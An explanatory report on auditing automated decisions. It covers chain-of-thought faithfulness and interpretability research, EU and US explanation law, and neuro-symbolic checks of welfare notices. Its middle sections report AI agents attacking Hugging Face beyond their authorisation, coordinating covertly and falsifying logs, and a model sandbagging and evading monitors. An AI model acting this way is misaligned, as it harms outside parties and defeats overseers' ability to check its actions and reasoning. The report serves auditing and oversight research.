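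Researchers can test a chain of thought with the same comparison that the auditor used on the CV. They add a cue that changes the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues included an answer attributed to an expert and a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons in their chains of thought. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* says this refutes the simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the chain of thought. This is a limited result, because the written reasoning can still contribute much to the answer even when some influence bypasses it.

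Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detailed reasoning is not a reliable sign to an auditor that the explanation is complete. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

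Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely made a model switch to the wrong answer.

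| Hint | Answers it changed | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

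The rates also depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude was the judge. Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint, whereas the phrase search counted any mention of the professor, even if the model then claimed to have reached the answer by itself.

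Another weakness of the design is that it used only one run in each condition. A model that was unsure of its answer might have switched to the hinted option by chance, or because any extra text would have changed its answer. The study would then count the model as failing to acknowledge an influence that didn't exist. Young set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, so the true rates of acknowledgement may be somewhat higher.

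Even so, how much an auditor can learn from a cue's absence in the chain of thought depends on how often the model acknowledges the cues that influence it, which varies between models. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the mosque influenced the rejection, and the chain of thought doesn't mention it. If the model acknowledges 25% of the cues that influence it, and never mentions one that doesn't, the chance only falls to 16%. If it acknowledges 90%, the chance falls to about 2%. She would need to know the rate for this model and this kind of cue, since a rate for one kind may be useless for another. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

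The candidate is likely to see even less. Young's keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short final answer will leave out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, an employer that stores only the final answer loses the more informative text.

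Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes how to detect it by asking logically contradictory questions. A model might say yes both when asked whether candidate A is stronger than candidate B and when asked whether B is stronger than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't reflect a sound comparison. The paper found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

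### When the model has to write its reasoning down

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes the best case for reading chains of thought. It argues that the hints in the earlier experiments were too easy to use. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing out any reasoning, so there is little reason to expect its chain of thought to mention the hint. Planning sabotage is more complicated, so a model would probably have to work through it in writing.

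METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One used an email with instructions to solve a brainteaser and add 4 to the result. The questions were mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer implied that it had used the clue. This inference isn't certain, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail ten times in a row in 35% of cases, but it is much safer than relying on a single baseline run.

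The researchers tested two Claude models and a Qwen model. In 21,272 runs where the model needed to write in order to use the clue, they found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments, because a model passes even if it attributes a number to a dream, as long as it then does the clue's arithmetic line by line.

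METR also gave OpenAI's o3 model the reasoning but not the clue, and asked whether the solution was genuine. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It caught about 99% even when the clue was simple enough to use without writing about it.

That last result probably wouldn't carry over to the job application. Solving a hard mathematics problem takes a long derivation, and a reader can notice when it is missing, but a rejection doesn't need one. Most CVs contain something that could justify rejection, and a model can pick up the word "mosque" without lengthy reasoning. False alarms would also be a burden. If 10 decisions in 10,000 depended on a forbidden cue, a detector with these error rates would flag about ten decisions that did and 380 that didn't. The auditor could then use reruns to separate them.

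### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor with white-box access can look for the cue's effect in the model's internal calculations. In 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace a single output through a language model, called an attribution graph. One neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model, which imitates parts of the original using units with more specific meanings, such as "Texas" or "capital city". To explain one output, they proceeded roughly as follows:

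1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. Adjust the replacement model to this prompt by copying the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and adding correction terms wherever the imitation falls short.
3. Calculate how much each active unit contributes to later units and to the output.
4. Remove the weak links and group similar units together.

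*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one of Anthropic's two papers on the method, describes a model that has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One path in the graph leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then to "Austin". Because the replacement model might have reached the right answer by a different route from the original, the researchers intervened in the original model. When they replaced its internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento".

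The researchers judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Unlike a researcher, an auditor can't choose the prompts that work, because she has to explain the decision somebody complained about. At that success rate, she would usually fail to find a satisfactory explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a newer tool called the Jacobian lens. It produces a list of words that the model's internal state makes it more likely to say, now or later. At each layer, a language model holds a vector h, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. The lens uses the matrix

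J = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h

which measures how a small change in h affects the final layer's vectors at the same position and all later ones. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so that J reflects what h generally disposes the model to say and not just its role in one text. The researchers multiply h by J, apply the model's usual last step, which turns a vector into scores for words, and read off the highest-scoring words.

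When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test as a test. When the researchers suppressed these representations, previously hidden malicious behaviour sometimes appeared. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

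If the lens showed "Muslim" while the model read the CV, the auditor would know that the model had represented the candidate's religion. To learn whether this affected the recommendation, she would have to suppress the representation and see whether the chance of an interview changed. If the word didn't appear, the model could still have used the candidate's religion. The basic lens covers only concepts that the model writes as a single token (a word or part of a word), and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues also find that much automatic processing happens outside the representations the lens detects.

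Such experiments also need to be audited. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a neural network produced a particular behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because of the methods they used.

They use activation patching to explain how this can happen. In the job application, the auditor would run the model on both versions of the CV, copy the internal values of one component k from the community-centre run into the mosque run, and calculate

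Δ(k) = F(mosque run with k replaced) − F(mosque run)

where F measures the preference for an interview. A large Δ(k) suggests that the component carries the effect of the word. But the ranking of components can change if she measures F in probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them, or if she chooses a different comparison text. Copied values can also put the model into a state that never arises in normal use, and a large effect may then be an artefact. To show that a set of components explains the behaviour, she also has to check that each one is necessary, meaning that the set reproduces the behaviour less well without it.

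Lan and colleagues recommend further checks, such as running the method on a model with shuffled weights, where it should find nothing, and reporting the cases where it failed. They propose a public platform where researchers could post failed replications and criticisms at any time and gradually turn them into guidelines. The guidelines are general for now, and Lan and colleagues warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

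### What the agents' transcripts showed

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands or sending messages. An auditor can therefore compare a record of the agent's actions with its stated reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why they did it.

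In the test, each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. To check how complete this material was, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity, although most transcripts had small gaps.

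Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on other AI agents to read them. They had these agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and these were the most common:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the program that scored the test, or gain access to it | 97 |
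| To find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |

The analysis classified about 60 agents as motivated mainly by the scoring program, and about 30 by solutions or transcripts. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer. The cautious wording is appropriate because the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Small changes in the criteria could also change the results substantially. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, while some looser searches found about 50%.

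The AI analysts' reports were also open to doubt. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One analyst did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the analysts but said they might have missed it.

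The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions is stronger, because many said so in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task, but it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts. Finding none in 30 randomly chosen transcripts would still be compatible with nearly 10% of agents having reached that conclusion.

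The agents' statements are more believable because the agents don't seem to have written them for a reader. Many wrongly thought the scorer would check their recorded actions, and looked for ways to falsify the record. At least 96 transcripts contain log entries that show a different command from the one the agent ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, though it can't rule out better-hidden ones. The agents showed no interest in altering their chains of thought. They had tampered with part of the log, which an investigator would normally trust over an account of motives, but their written reasoning often explained what they were trying to do.

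An agent's reasoning can't replace a record of what it did. One agent considered an experiment that would probably ruin its own task but might help hundreds of others. Its reasoning ended with a decision to go ahead, but METR could not confirm that the agent ran the experiment.

The investigators also couldn't test the agents' motives by experiment, because OpenAI had shut down the main model and didn't let them query it. With access, they could have restarted agents from the moment they discovered the attack, told half of them that the scorer would never look at their transcripts, and compared how many in each half joined. Without such a test, conclusions about motives rest on what the agents wrote and how well it fits what they did. OpenAI also set the dates in scope, could remove confidential details from the published report, and limited direct quotations from the reasoning to thirty.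 METR says the removals were not important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### A chain of thought that shows less

Investigations like METR's depend on models continuing to write revealing reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, said that the model's "monitorability" was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

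OpenAI gives reasons not to overinterpret this. Its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and it found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It thinks evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which agrees with METR's 2025 results. It also says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That figure is less reassuring if the flags depend on the chain of thought, because a model that wrote less about its misbehaviour would then receive fewer flags.

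Besides the decrease in the evasion tests, monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the model's system card (the company's technical report on its safety), quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Another passage from the card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, says that monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

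Changes in model design could move more of a model's reasoning out of the text it writes. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until a model's reasoning was completely hidden from people, though they said the technique didn't necessarily make Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

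OpenAI says the results show that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. One such method is rerunning the job application, which works however little the model writes. But like the postcode test, it requires the auditor to already suspect a particular cue. It also takes far less computation to run a short recommendation 400 times than to do the same with an agent that works for days. When a run is too long to repeat, the auditor has to rely more on what the model wrote.

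## What the law requires an organisation to say about a decision

An organisation that makes a decision has the legal duty to explain it, regardless of what a model wrote about its reasons. In Finland, a man asked why a lender had automatically rejected his loan application. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports the case, which the Dutch data protection authority uses to show why explanations matter. The explanation helped the man because it revealed a reason that the lender should not have used.

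The cause of an output is a fact about the system, such as a feature that decided the score. A legal justification is a ground on which the law allows the organisation to act. The Finnish lender could state the cause but had no good justification for it. Applicant B's lender would have the opposite problem if it gave "insufficient length of employment" as its reason for refusing the loan. That ground is lawful almost everywhere, but it is only part of the cause, because a favoured postcode would also have reversed the refusal.

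Most laws on explanations require an organisation to state its reasons for a decision so that the person affected can find out whether those reasons were lawful. These laws cover only the explanation, so a lender could explain a refusal perfectly and still have broken discrimination law.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can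 still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether an organisation makes such decisions about them. "At least in those cases", it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them the likely consequences.

Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71 does, and recitals are introductory text that helps courts interpret the GDPR but creates no rights by itself. In 2016, Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting the right in the binding text but had left it in the recital. They also noted that Articles 13 and 14 use the same words about "logic" as Article 15, but for notices that people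 receive before any decision is made. If the words mean the same thing in Article 15, a general description of the system is enough.

Selbst and Powles disagreed later that year. They argued that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate an explanation of a system from an explanation of its decisions. For example, if B knows the lending rule's points for each feature and its pass mark, B can work out the score of 3 and see why the lender refused.

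### SCHUFA and the meaning of a decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered these questions in two cases about credit scores. The first (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender refused a loan to a person the Court calls OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied scores to lenders.

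In December 2023, the Court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA could say that the lender had made the decision. According to a Dutch government summary published by the Dutch parliament, the ruling applies even if a human makes the final decision.

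The judgment leaves some doubt about how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. In OQ's case, the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A lender that treats an outside score as one factor among ten could argue that its practice is different. An auditor could test this argument by counting how often the lender departs from the score.

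### Dun & Bradstreet and the content of an explanation

In the second case (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked for an explanation. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information from Dun & Bradstreet suggested that CK's credit was good, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

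In February 2025, the Court settled the main point of the earlier dispute. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step.

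The Court suggested that an organisation could instead tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not say which changes the organisation must mention, so B's lender could still leave out postcode.

The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A company therefore can't withhold an explanation just by calling its model a trade secret, but the person may still have to rely on an official's reading of the evidence.

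### The AI Act and the new credit directive

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk systems are those listed in Annex III, apart from those used in critical infrastructure, and include systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

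The lending rule may fall outside the Act, which is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. If the lender had used machine learning to choose the points for each feature, the same formula could count as AI. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision, because the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply then.

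The starting date of the right to explanation in Article 86 is open to argument. It was originally 2 August 2026. A 2026 amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for Annex III systems, and National Law Review gives their new date as 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, and the European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus postponed only parts of the chapter on high-risk systems. If the final wording does the same, a person could argue that the right already applies. The organisation could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were also postponed, so there is not yet any high-risk system for Article 86 to cover. Under either argument, the right applies from December 2027.

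European lenders will face a more specific duty sooner. From 20 November 2026, the new Consumer Credit Directive will let people ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of any credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data, even if a human makes the final decision. According to an analysis in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, a draft Dutch rule using the same phrase provides the same rights as the GDPR, in slightly different words.

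### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically blocking drivers from its platform. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The French regulator, CNIL, which cooperated on the case, says in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) which blocks counted as automated decisions. Sterling gives Uber's response in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

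| Reason for the block | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, such as needless detours to raise the fare | Automated, according to the authority; Uber says these blocks were usually brief | Not part of the finding as CNIL describes it; Uber says a human reviewed these cases |
| Low customer ratings | Automated, according to the authority | Automated, according to the authority; Uber denies it |

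The authority found that no human had taken part in the automated decisions, so it did not have to decide how much review would have been enough. It has addressed that question elsewhere. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes a 2025 draft in which the authority said that a reviewer must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when necessary. Under the later guidance, reviewers should also consider relevant factors that the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

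Uber breached Article 22 whether or not the drivers had cheated, because even a driver who had taken needless detours was entitled to have a human involved in the decision. An audit of how accurately Uber detected fraud would have missed this breach. To find it, an auditor would have to check who reviewed each case, what they saw and whether they could reverse the result.

The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. As PPC Land explains, Uber should have informed drivers about the logic involved and the likely consequences, and a message that it had deactivated their account did not do this.

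Uber has appealed, calling the fine disproportionate partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason, so it leaves out drivers whom Uber temporarily blocked on suspicion of fraud. Uber also says its current policies include human review and drivers can contest suspensions. PPC Land and Sterling date the conduct to 2018–2022, while DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) gives 2020–2022.

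Lawmakers may also change Article 22. PPC Land reports that a separate Commission proposal, the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, would turn the article from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. In a report by the Staten-Generaal (2026), experts objected that the proposed changes to these safeguards go beyond the technical adjustments an omnibus law is meant to make.

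### The Dutch draft on explanations

Four months before the fine, the Dutch authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. Hogan Lovells describes two kinds of explanation in it. Organisations must offer a general one to everybody, usually before they make a decision. On request, they must also explain the specific decision, including:

- the personal data that counted as factors
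- the weight of each factor in this decision, and intermediate results such as scores
- how the data led to the outcome

The draft also sorts models by how easily an organisation can explain them. Small rule-based systems and small decision trees are the easiest. For more complex models, the authority discusses SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, but it cites a study that found none of them explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. For the most opaque models, it says no adequate technique seems to exist yet. An organisation should find out whether it can explain a model's decisions before using the model.

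The authority rejects a language model's explanations of itself. In the authority's example, reported by PPC Land, a model answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9 and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the draft suggests that an organisation using an opaque language model may find it practically impossible to make automated decisions that comply with the law.

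The commentary also gives the case against such a strict view. Explanation laws generally don't require perfect explanations, and an organisation can still describe the data it used, its policies, the model version, its tests of the model and the opportunities for human review. But none of this would tell a rejected job candidate whether a line about a mosque had counted against them. Rerunning the application with a different line could show this, and that might be enough under *Dun & Bradstreet*, because the Court accepted that an organisation could explain a result by describing how different data would have changed it. The authority could reply that such tests cover only the changes somebody thought to try.

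The draft allows organisations to limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or prevent manipulation, but not to refuse one altogether. They must say that they have limited it and why. The guidance was still a draft when the consultation closed on 26 May. In its notice for a CPDP workshop that month, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority promised a final version later in 2026.

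### Principal reasons in US credit law

In the US, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, or tell them how to get those reasons, whether or not the decision was automated. This duty comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The reasons must include the principal ones, and the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

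Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary also describes two ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

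Under the lending rule, three of the 32 possible profiles score exactly 4. One has employment and savings, another has these plus income and a default, and the third has income and a favoured postcode. If all profiles are equally common, the comparison for B is as follows:

| Factor | B's points | Average at the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Employment | 0 | 1.33 | 1 |
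| Savings | 0 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Default | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |

Employment and savings tie for the largest shortfall under both of the commentary's methods, and postcode comes third. The lender therefore has no basis for reporting employment and leaving out savings. It is less certain whether the lender must also report postcode. B could argue that postcode was a principal reason because a different postcode would have reversed the refusal. The lender could answer that B lost only one point for postcode and that it ranks last among the three shortfalls.

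The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that issues Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it said that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for a decision. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick a reason from the regulation's sample form unless it reflects the real one. For example, if a model counted an applicant's profession against them, "insufficient projected income" would probably not meet the requirement.

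The circulars are guidance, and the CFPB can withdraw them without changing Regulation B. It withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025, so an auditor should check the status of both circulars before relying on them. She can base her case against an inaccurate letter on the regulation and its commentary.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado has repealed its 2024 AI Act and replaced it with SB 26-189. According to Mondaq, the new law's requirements begin in 2027 and apply when an automated system materially influences a "consequential decision" in one of several areas, including employment. The law covers existing employees as well as job applicants, and it includes decisions about pay.

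The law is broader than Article 22 because it can cover a decision even if a human genuinely and independently reviews it. It can also cover simple software that applies fixed rules or thresholds, so the lending rule could be covered even if it isn't AI. However, the law excludes certain fraud-prevention activities. Some suspensions like Uber's might therefore fall outside it, but that exclusion would not apply to deactivations for low ratings.

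According to the commentary, laws of this kind commonly require businesses to explain their automated decisions, and some require reasons for each decision, but the laws generally don't require businesses to disclose source code or model weights. The repealed Colorado Act required businesses to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, which lenders in Colorado must do anyway under Regulation B.

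### Would the letter to B be enough?

Suppose B's lender makes its decision automatically and gives "insufficient length of employment" as the only reason, even after B asks for an explanation.

| Law | Is the letter enough? |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably not. It gives one change that would have helped, but not the procedure that the lender applied. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not, if the system counts as AI and no other EU law already gives B the right. It doesn't describe the system's role, and postcode was arguably a main element of the decision. |
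| Regulation B | No, because it leaves out savings. Whether it must name postcode is open to argument. |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | It may depend on how much detail the state requires about an individual decision. Regulation B applies as well, so the letter would still be unlawful. |

The lender's best argument under the GDPR is that the Court wanted short, useful explanations and accepted that an explanation could describe how different data would have changed the result. Real models can have thousands of nearby counterfactuals, and no letter could list them all. B can reply that the Court also required an explanation of the principles "actually applied", so that people could check and contest the result. B can't contest the use of postcode without knowing about it. The Dutch draft supports B, because under it a specific explanation should include the data used as factors and the weight of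 each one.

The reply is stronger for B because the lender could fully explain the decision in two sentences: "You needed four points and had three, all for your income. Long employment, savings or a postcode in our favoured area would each have been enough."

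## Neuro-symbolic audits, which combine learned models with logic

B's lender could explain its refusal in two sentences because its rule has only five features. A welfare office applies long regulations, and someone who gets a letter from it may not know whether the law supports the reason given. To find out, an auditor has to understand both the letter and the regulations and work out whether they are consistent. A solver is good at the logic but can't read ordinary prose, while a language model can read it but may reason badly or misstate its reasons.

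A neuro-symbolic system combines learned neural models with explicit rules or logical reasoning. Auditors can use this combination in three ways:

- A language model translates a law and a letter into logic, and a solver checks one against the other.
- Explicit rules check what a neural system produces, such as the next action an agent proposes.
- Developers build the decision system itself with readable intermediate steps, which an auditor can inspect and change.

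### Checking a welfare letter against the law

CalFresh is California's version of SNAP, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. When a county approves, refuses, reduces or ends someone's benefits, it must send a "notice of action" that explains the legal basis. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that checks whether the reasons in these notices fit the regulations. The system needs only the notice, the facts and the law, so it works the same way whether a neural network, a fixed set of rules or a caseworker made the decision.

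The system works in five steps:

1. Software extracts legal terms from the regulations, such as "gross income" and "household", and builds a fixed vocabulary. It merges terms that an embedding model, which compares meanings numerically, rates as nearly the same.
2. OpenAI's o1 model translates each provision into a logical rule that uses only this vocabulary. The system stores the rule with the number of the provision.
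3. o1 translates the reason in the county's notice in the same way.
4. Software takes the facts of the case, such as household size and income, from the record of an appeal hearing.
5. An SMT solver checks whether the rules, the notice, the facts and the outcome can all be true together.

One of the cases concerns a man in San Diego County who lived alone. He worked 14 hours a week for $12 an hour and received $900 in unemployment benefits every two weeks. The county converted these amounts to $728.11 and $1,950.30 a month, for a total of $2,678.41. It ended his CalFresh benefits, saying that his "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one".

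The relevant provision, §63-409.111, becomes

GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize) → ¬Eligible

The county's reason becomes a formula of the same form. The facts are a household size of 1, a gross income of $2,678.41 and a limit of $2,082, and the outcome is ¬Eligible. The solver returns "satisfiable", so nothing in the notice contradicts the encoded law.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla then changed the outcome to "eligible" and left everything else as it was. The rule and the income imply that the man is not eligible, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". It can also return an unsatisfiable core, a set of statements that can't all be true but that no longer conflict if any one is removed. Here the core pointed to §63-409.111, so the auditor or the applicant's lawyer knows which provision to read.

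Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that the same conflict can have several cores. Here, the county's reason repeats the legal rule, so the reversed outcome would contradict the notice even if the auditor deleted the statute.

### Fifty cases and fifty reversed outcomes

The researchers took 50 cases from California's public register of appeal decisions, ten on each of five subjects. They reversed the outcome of each case to create 50 contradictions. The solver should accept the originals and reject the reversed versions.

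| Subject | Originals accepted | Reversed versions rejected | F1 for locating the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student status | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.64 |
| Income | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.51 |
| Residency | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.83 |
| Resources | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 |

The paper reports an overall accuracy of 0.977, although the figures for the five subjects average 0.98.

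F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls if the solver misses the expected provision or also names others. According to the paper, the cores consistently included the expected provision. If they always did, an F1 of 0.51 means that about a third of the provisions named in the income cases were the expected ones. That still narrows the search considerably, but a lawyer would have to read every provision named.

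The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because reversed outcomes are easy to catch. A county is unlikely to write that someone's income is too high and then approve the benefits, and anyone who read such a letter would notice the problem without knowing the law. Real notices can contain subtler errors, such as applying the wrong limit, counting income that the law exempts or overlooking an exception. According to the paper's abstract, the method reveals violations even when explanations seem reasonable to human readers, but the experiment doesn't test this.

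Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla describe their tests as controlled cases that show what the system can do, not how it would perform in every institution. A harder test would use notices that a judge later overturned. The register records how each appeal ended, so researchers could run this test on existing data.

### Why a consistent reason can still be wrong

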